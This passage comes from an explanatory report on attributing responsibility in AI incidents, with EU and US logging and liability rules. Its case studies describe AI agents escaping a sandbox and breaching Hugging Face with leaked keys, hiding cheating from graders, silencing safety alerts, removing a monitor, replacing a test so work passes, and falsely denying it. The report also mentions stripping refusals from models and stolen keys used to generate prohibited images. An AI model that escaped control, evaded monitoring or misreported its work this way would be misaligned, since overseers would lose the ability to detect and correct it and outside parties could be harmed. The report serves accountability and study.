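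The expert should also disclose how many comparisons they made. Comparing the chatbot with 4,000 unrelated models at a 5% threshold would produce about 200 false matches on average. A simple correction is to multiply the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons. This hardly affects a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, but a p-value of 0.001 would no longer be evidence of a match. Hourly tracking has the same problem, since a 5% threshold would produce about 438 false alarms per model each year. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms.

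A low p-value doesn't by itself show that one model descends from another. The value of 0.00001 for the two separate Pythia models was strong evidence that they agreed more than the controls did, but neither descended from the other. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the errors that come from poor controls or similar training data, and can only measure them on models with known histories. An expert should report those measurements along with the p-value, preferably for models like the one in dispute, because a test validated on general models with under four billion parameters may perform differently on a large medical one.

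Even the exact tests can't justify a claim that the chance of error is one in 10⁶⁰, because somebody might have tested the wrong file or trusted a wrong label, as users of the mislabelled Pythia model did. If a test made no false matches on 141 pairs known to be unrelated, a common rule of thumb would put the false-match rate below about 2% (3 ÷ 141), though this treats pairs that share models as independent. The expert should give both numbers and explain that the first covers only chance.

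A failure to find a match also needs careful interpretation. The similarity test misses 10–20% of derived models even when nobody is trying to hide anything, and Nikolić and colleagues didn't design it to catch modifiers who are trying to evade it. A vendor shouldn't be able to present a negative result as proof that it trained the model itself. Training logs and early saved versions of the model would be more convincing evidence, and an honest developer would probably still have them.

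## Incidents in which records were used to find who was responsible

Several companies have had to trace incidents to whoever was responsible. Microsoft was looking for people who used aliases to hide their identities, while OpenAI found that its own AI agents were responsible. Nearly all public information about these cases comes from companies involved in them, and each had an interest in how the events were described.

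### What investigators need to see

After an aircraft crash, investigators trace the pilot's mistake back through conditions in the cockpit and supervision of the crew to decisions by the airline's management. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach to AI agents.

They sort the possible causes into three groups. System factors stay the same wherever the agent is used, such as its training data and system prompt. Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as an unclear request or a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it. Cognitive errors are the agent's own failures to understand its information or act on it properly. To find out which causes applied, an investigator needs:

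- activity logs, including the user's prompts and the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works
- documentation of the system, such as the system prompt and any changes to it, along with access to the system for testing
- information about the tools the agent used, such as its browser and accounts, and what it had permission to do with them

Public databases of AI incidents seldom contain all this, because reporting is voluntary and companies leave out sensitive material such as chains of thought.

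Tool records can change an investigator's conclusion about who was responsible. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot normally looks up a customer's other medicines before it discusses doses, but the database was overloaded that day and the chatbot gave generic advice instead. The change log would show that somebody turned off the medical filter. An investigator who read only that log might blame the administrator for an injury that the failed lookup caused.

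Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts in *Beyond Predictable Paths* to work out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. Their proposed record includes what the agent reads from and writes to its memory, which agent delegated each task to which other agent, and the messages agents exchange. They want companies to plan this record while building the system, partly because the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs could run out before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly.

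### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

In July 2024 Microsoft found that somebody was using API keys stolen from its customers to generate prohibited images on the Azure OpenAI Service. The usage record easily showed which deployments had produced the images, but the accounts it identified belonged to the customers whose keys had been stolen.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a network with three roles. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often for payment, and users made images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. According to Microsoft, members collected keys that customers had exposed in public sources. Some customers had presumably been careless with their keys, but that is much less serious than making the images.

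In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people it couldn't identify. It named four of them in an amended complaint filed on 27 February 2025. They appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Identifying them took about seven months from the discovery of the images.

Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery". Discovery lets a party to a lawsuit demand evidence from others. A court order also let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on, and the court papers became public in January 2025. Members then began to discuss the case on channels that Microsoft was watching, which produced more evidence. One post gave the first name of a member known as "Fiz", who had supposedly leaked it on two programming sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile.

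Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. In one email, the sender accused "drago" of using and selling Azure access. Another email listed several aliases and described a service with over 3,500 users. Two of the aliases in these emails appear beside real names in the amended complaint.

Tips like these are useful leads but weak evidence, because the senders had an obvious reason to direct attention elsewhere and a name typed on a website may be false. Microsoft published screenshots of the tips without explaining how its investigators checked them.

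The complaint also shows how many degrees of identification there are between a name and nothing:

| Defendants or suspects | What Microsoft disclosed |
|---|---|
| Four alleged developers and suppliers of the tools | Name, alias and apparent country |
| A person in Illinois, linked to one of the tools | State only; Microsoft knows the identity and dropped its claims for now |
| An alleged supplier in Austria | Alias and apparent country |
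| Four users who allegedly made harmful images | Aliases |
| Three users who allegedly gained access but made nothing prohibited | Apparent countries: Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark |

Microsoft says it dropped the claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complications if criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case. It also identified someone in Florida and withheld the name for a similar reason. A suspect who is unnamed in a public document may therefore be someone the investigators have already identified.

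Microsoft's main claims concern how the defendants got into its computers. It alleges that they committed computer fraud by using stolen credentials, and that they broke the copyright law that forbids circumventing technical protections. It also brings claims under trademark and racketeering law, and two under Virginia law for interfering with its property and its contracts. Microsoft is suing even the three users who made nothing prohibited, because its case against them rests on the alleged unauthorized access rather than on what they made.

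One broad paragraph of the complaint alleges that every defendant assisted the others, knew what they were doing and benefited from it. If a court accepts this, Microsoft won't have to fill a gap in the records by proving which supplier's tool produced which image.

Microsoft also alleged that the network stripped provenance data from the images. Anyone who then found one online would have had no embedded label linking it to the AI service. Removing the label wouldn't have affected the records on Microsoft's own computers, but victims wouldn't have had access to those records.

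So far, this is only Microsoft's side of the case. The court's early orders allowed Microsoft to seize the website, but such orders don't decide whether the defendants did what the complaint alleges. The four named defendants appear to live outside the United States, so a judgment against them might be hard to enforce. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the US and abroad.

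### An unnamed employee and Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's explanation that a change to the system prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

xAI called the change an unauthorised modification. In its public statement it dated the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and said that whoever made it had got around the company's normal review of prompt changes. It didn't name anyone.

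The precise time suggests that xAI had a change log, and a log that detailed would normally also show which account made the change. The company may have known within minutes who was responsible and treated it as a staff matter. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the investigation had traced the change to a person, a shared account, or nobody. They also couldn't check whether the change was unauthorised, since that depended on xAI's own description of its rules.

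Afterwards, xAI said it would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub. The public history gives outsiders a dated record of the prompt that they didn't have before, but they still have to trust xAI that the published prompt is the one Grok receives.

### How OpenAI found that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face

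In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measured how well its models could exploit security flaws. To see what the models could do, it ran the test without the classifiers, system prompts and automated reviewer that protect its commercial products. OpenAI had approved this exemption itself. An isolated computing environment was supposed to contain the agents instead.

The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and looked for answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. By escaping isolation, they had bypassed a second safeguard, this time without anyone's permission.

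Hugging Face had to investigate as the target of the attack, which involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 logged events with help from GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own hardware. It turned to that model because the guardrails on hosted models couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

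On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible. The login records would not have shown who was, because the agents had used keys that belonged to Hugging Face's users, which they had found exposed online. The first names in the record again belonged to bystanders.

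Some of the agents' traffic also passed through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's chief technology officer as saying that the customer had left the application open for anyone to use and that Modal's own platform wasn't compromised. An investigator who traced the network addresses only as far as this application could have suspected the customer, which had merely configured it badly.

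### The matching evidence of 20 July

On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network, but nothing in the alert suggested a connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI describes in its technical report how its staff found the connection. They traced the activity to ExploitGym and discovered that the agents had been storing files in an account at an outside company. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and got in touch with Hugging Face again. The two companies then compared notes:

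- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack.
- The name of an OpenAI server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same outside storage account had turned up there too.

OpenAI's server and the agents' storage account also appeared in the victim's evidence, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for that. The matching credentials alone were weaker evidence, because another thief might have had them. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and announced its involvement on 21 July, ten days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

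This attribution is better supported than those in the other cases because two companies with separate records and different interests reached the same conclusion, and OpenAI had strong reasons to prefer a different one. The attribution might have taken much longer if Hugging Face had said nothing, since OpenAI's investigators would have found some stolen credentials without knowing that anyone was looking for the thief.

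### Which agent did what

Hugging Face could use its records to show what the attacker had done to its systems, while OpenAI could use its own to look up which model had done it and read the reasoning that led to each step.

OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an experimental model it never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model with reduced safeguards for the test, repeated one of the attacks and copied some private data into a public dataset. As with a shared administrator password, the account name could not have shown which agent was responsible, because hundreds of OpenAI's research jobs shared one login for the internal service that the agents exploited.

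The chains of thought also showed that at least one agent had considered whether it had permission. In August OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quoted an agent that had noted it was attacking an outside company with a leaked key and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on to get the solution. In late July Fortune (2026) had summarised Hugging Face's findings by writing that the AI didn't know it was hacking. A Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the employee may still be right that the agents didn't set out to do damage.

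Chains of thought may not always be this revealing. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned to hide the behaviour. A company that trains its models this way could lose some of its best evidence.

OpenAI also found that the agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the automated grader wouldn't notice the cheating. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is only partly reassuring, because a successful attempt would be the hardest to observe.

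An investigator could find causes in each of Ezell and colleagues' categories. One system factor was that training had sometimes rewarded earlier versions of the model for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch. The test was a contextual factor. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The cognitive error was that the agents noticed an action was probably not allowed and took it anyway.

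### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's records contained signs of trouble weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of them and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own timeline bears this out:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The wider significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
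| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that somebody had gained administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, closed some of the gaps and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | Restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| 19 July | The alert that led to Hugging Face | Stopped the test and investigated |

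The agents were on the internet again by 8 July. The pharmacy's filter stayed off for three weeks because nobody read an alert. In OpenAI's case, people read the alerts, opened investigations and identified the test responsible, but the people with different pieces of the evidence didn't combine them in time.

The warnings make it harder to say who was responsible. The agents' actions led to the break-in, but so did a decision on 27 June to let the test continue and another in early July to restart it. The report attributes the first decision to "on-call response staff" and doesn't name anyone. Leaving out names may well be fair to employees who made a reasonable decision with partial information, but it also means that the public record identifies the company but no individuals.

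OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI almost certainly knew what to look for when it designed that monitoring, so the claim is better evidence that the monitoring would catch a repeat of this incident than that it would catch a different one.

### Whether the missing safeguards caused the attack

OpenAI later ran a test similar to the one the pharmacy would need. It ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and supporting software from its coding product and compared the results with those from the bare setup it uses for research. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the test was lower with the product's prompt and software, in some cases less than 1% of its level in the bare setup. OpenAI also showed some of the original runs to its automated reviewer, a second model that checks risky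 actions before they go ahead. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

These experiments provide better evidence on causation than the other cases do, and they suggest that the exemption mattered a great deal. But OpenAI ran them itself and calls them preliminary. The result also suits OpenAI because it sells the protected version, even if it makes the decision to run the unprotected one look worse.

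OpenAI brought in outsiders to check parts of its account. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main technical findings. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a separate report on the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI arranged their review, which concerned the models' behaviour and its causes, so it was not meant to determine which employees had approved what.

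The companies have since corrected their first announcements. Dubach (2026) notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services and clarified that its Astra model wasn't involved. He regards dated corrections as a good sign because they preserve a record of what each organisation knew and when. An investigator should save every version, since the first may be the only record of what a company believed at the time.

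Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. When OpenAI came forward, The Record reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

Attribution took longer in Australia. TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) mentions that in September 2026 the authorities there alleged that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government healthcare portal earlier in the year. The portal belonged to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June, and the government heard about it roughly three months later. Hugging Face found out who was responsible in nine days, largely because it had noticed the attack and published what it knew. A victim that doesn't notice an attack depends on whoever was responsible to find the evidence and admit it.

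### An agent that denied removing a monitor

By autumn 2026 OpenAI was publishing such cases regularly. In September it set up a process that lets any employee flag a model's unexpected behaviour for investigation, and it released six reports at the same time. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) describes these as individual cases that don't show how common the problem is.

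Two of the six incidents show the risk of relying on an agent's own account of its work. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes. An unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its own work, to disregard its normal constraints, and OpenAI found 27 instances of this.

On 20 October OpenAI published a report on two more incidents in which agents had weakened its misalignment monitoring, the software that checks for models acting against their instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives a detailed account.

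In the first incident, dated 3 October, a researcher asked an agent to turn employees' Slack feedback into test tasks and told it not to post on Slack while it searched. When the monitor stalled, the agent concluded that the ban on posting didn't cover safety alerts. A subagent, an agent working under it, agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The first agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress them, and the subagent did so.

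The monitor kept logging its findings, but flags no longer reached anybody. An investigator could still reconstruct what had happened from the log, but nobody had any reason to start investigating.

OpenAI discovered the second incident on 6 October. A user had asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to move a program to a new setup, following an existing example. Another agent had told this agent never to disable the monitor. But when it passed the job to a subagent, it weakened the instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example. Both agents treated the phrase as permission to remove the monitor.

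The agents' reports can be set against what OpenAI found:

| | What the agent told the user | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | It had sent no messages | The lists of people who receive safety alerts were empty, and the software had to suppress alerts before it could save a result |
| 6 October | The work was done; when asked, it hadn't removed the monitor | The monitor was gone, and a test that required it had given way to one that required its absence |

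The first statement was apparently true but misleading, and the second was false. The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it* quotes the agent as saying that it "did not remove an enabled monitor", which could be read as a quibble over whether the monitor was switched on at the time. OpenAI treats the statement as a false denial, and the replaced test supports that reading because it dealt specifically with whether monitoring should be present.

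The user was right to ask, but the answer alone would not have been enough, because the changes to the code were better evidence than the agent's description of them, just as the pharmacy should trust its change log over an administrator's memory. The replaced test is the more troubling change, because a company that relied on automated tests would have seen a pass with the monitor missing and a failure if anyone put it back.

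The messages between the agents also show that the first agent received a firm rule but passed a vague one to the subagent. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend keeping records of delegation. Without one here, an investigator might have blamed the subagent for ignoring a rule it had never received.

### Who was responsible when no person removed the safeguard

No person switched off either monitor or asked an agent to. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the agents treated routine coding instructions as permission. The users seem to have done nothing wrong, and the agents can't be held liable. Responsibility therefore falls on OpenAI, which built the agents, deployed them and decided what they could change.

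TechSpot reports that OpenAI doesn't require monitoring for tests of weaker models comparable to GPT-6 Luna. Nothing checks which model is using this exemption, so a stronger model could set up a test incorrectly and avoid monitoring.

OpenAI had seen several cases in which an agent launched a new job with monitoring turned off. The agent itself was still monitored, so the records would show that it had started the job, but much less about what happened next.

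OpenAI has since told its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable the monitoring. The company also plans to define monitoring requirements for every type of job and automatically end any job that doesn't meet them. In October, neither incident had received the highest severity rating, the only one that alerts the security team immediately, and nothing had stopped either run automatically.

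OpenAI says it doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation" for the agents' behaviour. They may have been too strongly inclined to finish the job, or they may tend to avoid being watched. OpenAI plans to rerun the agents from the same points to see how often they make the same choice, and to examine the models' internal computations.

All the press accounts rely on OpenAI's report. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing story about its own product, so the basic facts are probably right. Outsiders are less able to judge what the report left out. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, notes that OpenAI listed no outside parties affected. This also means that no affected company, such as Hugging Face, has a second set of logs to compare with OpenAI's.

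### How far each record led

| Incident | Most useful record | Who held it | Time to attribution | Party identified | Still unknown to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Usage records, then court discovery and members' own messages | Microsoft, and the members themselves | About seven months from discovery to the first names | Four named defendants, on Microsoft's allegation | The names of the other suspects, and how Microsoft checked the tips |
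| Grok's instructions | The time of the prompt change | xAI | A cause within days, but never a public name | An unnamed person who bypassed review | Who made the change, and why |
| Hugging Face | Matching credentials, a server name and a storage account | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI, by its own admission, and two of its models | Which employees let the tests continue |
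| Australian health portal | Not public | Not public | About three months before the government heard | OpenAI, on the authorities' allegation | How anyone found the access |
| Disabled monitoring | Changed code and the agents' messages | OpenAI | At most 17 days, counting to publication | OpenAI's own agents, by its own admission | Why the agents did it, and how often others have |

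## Record-keeping duties and liability

In most of these incidents, the company that held the records also decided what to keep and how much to publish. Laws in the European Union and the United States now limit that choice, but the EU's main logging rules don't apply yet:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19, 25 and 26: logs and modifiers of high-risk systems | Start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
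| EU AI Act, duties for providers of general-purpose models | Started on 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | Start on 2 December 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | Covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 and AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

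The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, set the later dates. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The first date applies to systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring. The second applies to AI in regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

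An ordinary shop chatbot probably isn't high-risk. But if the pharmacy chain intended its chatbot to work out doses for individual patients, the chatbot could count as a medical device and come under the rules in August 2028. If it was already on the market by then, the rules would apply only once its design changed significantly.

### What the EU's logs have to contain

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in use.

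A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. If the provider relied on the medical filter to pass the assessment, switching it off would probably qualify. If the provider had planned to exempt some customers from the filter, and had assessed the system without it, switching it off for them probably wouldn't qualify, even though the filter is off in both cases.

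Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies minimum log contents for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, a log could arguably comply without naming the administrator who changed a setting. The article also doesn't require a hash chain or a copy of the log held by an outsider.

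*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many failures in work that people and AI systems share, such as confusion over who was meant to check an answer. For example, a log of the chatbot's messages wouldn't show whether a pharmacist was responsible for reviewing every dose but never saw this one.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for logs under a deployer's control. If a deployer runs an open-weight model on its own server, the developer has no logs to keep, so the whole duty falls on the deployer.

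If a deployer identifies a serious incident, Article 26 also requires it to tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Prompt notice would give the provider a chance to stop deleting the relevant conversations.

Many deployers may struggle to show that they comply. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

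### When a modifier takes over the provider's duties

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out three ways in which another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

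The chain could easily become a provider by repurposing a general chatbot to calculate doses, even without changing the weights or removing any filters.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it still has to help. Under the Digital Omnibus, it must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The Omnibus also adds breaches of these duties to the offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

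However, a provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the pharmacy with all the duties of a provider but few of the documents.

It is also unclear how much change is "substantial" for software that changes every few weeks. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the AI Office, the Commission's body for enforcing much of the Act, was still developing guidelines on this.

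### One third of the original training compute

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers must document how they built and tested the model and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk.

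The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies such a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap with a test and a number. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The number is an indicator of when this has happened:

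C(modification) > ⅓ × C(original)

Here C is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. If the modifier trains the same model further, the number of parameters doesn't change, so the comparison depends only on the amounts of training data.

Suppose somebody removes the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model whose developer trained it on 2 trillion tokens. They use 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each and go through them three times:

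5,000 × 500 × 3 = 7.5 million tokens

7.5 million ÷ 2 trillion ≈ 0.0004%

Reaching the one-third threshold would take about 667 billion tokens, 89,000 times as many as the small job used. If that job cost $200, about the most that Lermen and colleagues spent on a model of this size, reaching the threshold at the same price per token would cost nearly $18 million.

A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10²³ calculations for models without systemic risk and 100 times higher for models with systemic risk. The job in the example needs about 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations by the usual rule of thumb (six per parameter per token), which is about one ten-thousandth of the lower threshold. A program that removes refusals by editing the weights directly may use almost no training compute.

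The Commission chose a numerical threshold because it is easy to check, and accepts that few modifications currently reach it. The threshold is a sensible measure of how much a model has learned, but it is close to useless for measuring lost safeguards, because removing a model's refusals takes very little data compared with what teaching it a new skill can take.

A regulator could still apply the underlying test, because removing the refusals from a model that can help design weapons might significantly change its systemic risk, even if doing so takes little compute. The guidelines call the compute threshold "indicative", require a case-by-case assessment and don't bind the courts. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states more firmly that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A modifier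 who read only the FAQ would reasonably conclude that removing refusals carries no provider duties.

Even a modifier who crosses the threshold has fairly light duties in most cases. They must document only the modification and the data used for it. The full duties on systemic risk apply only if the original model was classified as posing systemic risk.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that if a modification is too small to create a new provider, neither the Act nor the guidelines establish who must make sure that the modified model complies. Possibly nobody has to update its documentation. For the pharmacy's investigators, this means that a model stripped of its safeguards can legally circulate in the EU with documentation that still describes the original model's refusals.

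The new bans on sexual images deal with safeguards much more directly. A provider breaks them by releasing a system intended to make such material. It also breaks them by releasing a system without reasonable safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". A deployer breaks them by using a system to make such material, including by circumventing its safeguards. Logs matter because providers must also correct misuse that they observe or people report, and a dated report would show when a provider found out.

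The regulation doesn't define a significant technical modification. Retraining a model is a less obvious example than it would once have seemed, because people with little technical skill can now use software to remove refusals automatically.

### The new product liability rules

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but an injured customer is more likely to want compensation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* lets injured people claim from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly covers software, including AI systems.

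EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for countries to write the directive into national law. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The old rules would therefore normally apply to an injury in January 2027 from a chatbot released in 2025, unless somebody had since modified the chatbot so much that it counted as a new product.

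The directive has its own definition of a substantial modification. A court first looks at whether product-safety law already sets a threshold. If not, the modification is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

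Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is liable as a manufacturer. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. A developer can therefore argue more strongly that the removal of safeguards was outside its control if its licence forbids removing them than if it permits any change.

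The original manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, this defence fails if the defect came from a substantial modification, software update or missing update within the manufacturer's control. A company that hosts its own model can update it at any time, so it will often struggle to use this defence. A developer has a better chance if its weights are on somebody else's server.

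The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a model with its safeguards removed for free may not be liable under it, though national negligence law could still apply. A company that builds that model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects.

Courts will have to decide whether a wrong dose is a defect or information. The pharmacy might argue that it is information, because the directive's preamble excludes information such as the contents of e-books. The customer could reply that the complaint is about software that produced a dangerous answer because a safety feature was missing, not about a text somebody wrote.

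### What a court may presume when a log is missing

Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains that claimants must still prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. Injured people have often failed to prove these because the manufacturer had all the evidence, so the directive gives claimants a right to disclosure.

The customer first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A screenshot of the answer and her hospital records might be enough. The court can then order the pharmacy to disclose relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. If the pharmacy fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective unless the pharmacy proves otherwise.

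The words "at its disposal" are important. A court can make a company compile scattered records into something readable, but it can't order the company to produce a log that never existed. The consequences depend on why the log is missing:

| Why the pharmacy has no log to show | Does the court presume a defect? |
|---|---|
| It has the log but doesn't obey the order | Yes |
| The law required the chatbot to have a logging function, and it had none | Yes, if the claimant proves the breach and the requirement was meant to prevent this kind of harm |
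| No law required a log, and nobody kept one | Not for that reason alone |
| It deleted the log on schedule before anybody complained | Not for that reason alone, though national rules on lost evidence may apply |

The directive's preamble mentions products that lack a logging function the law requires. This presumption will become much more useful for high-risk AI systems once Article 12 applies. Until then, a company that keeps no log may be better off than one that keeps a log and withholds it.

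Claimants can also use a presumption if the technology is so complicated that they still face excessive difficulties in proving their case after disclosure. If a claimant shows that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm, the court must presume that it was so. Missing records could add to her difficulties, but she still needs some evidence of her own.

Even when a defect is presumed, the court presumes that it caused the damage only if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect. An overdose after a chatbot recommended a double dose fits this condition well. The pharmacy could still rebut the presumption, for example with a log showing that the customer opened the conversation only after taking the tablets.

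A customer normally has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. There is also a general limit of ten years after the product reached the market. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so a deployer that deletes them on the first permitted day could destroy the best evidence two and a half years before the customer's deadline to sue.

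### Incident reports in California and New York

The main American rules concern far larger models and far larger disasters. California's SB 53 covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

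- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of the weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

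Most safeguard removals would not be reported. Changing a system prompt or switching off a separate filter doesn't modify the weights. Removing refusals from an open-weight model does, but the modification may not be "unauthorised" if the licence permits it. Even an unauthorised modification has to be reported only if somebody is hurt.

The law doesn't clearly cover the incidents at OpenAI either. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries. The case of the agent that removed its monitor and then denied doing so comes closer, because the fourth category describes deception about monitoring. But the developer would have to report it only if it also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes the first judgement on that. These reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, so an injured person couldn't use that law to get them.

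New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The broader bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have covered any critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including controls on who can modify a model, if the failure was clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to report such a failure even if it hadn't hurt anyone. Amendments in 2026 brought the law much closer to California's, so it is less useful for early warning.

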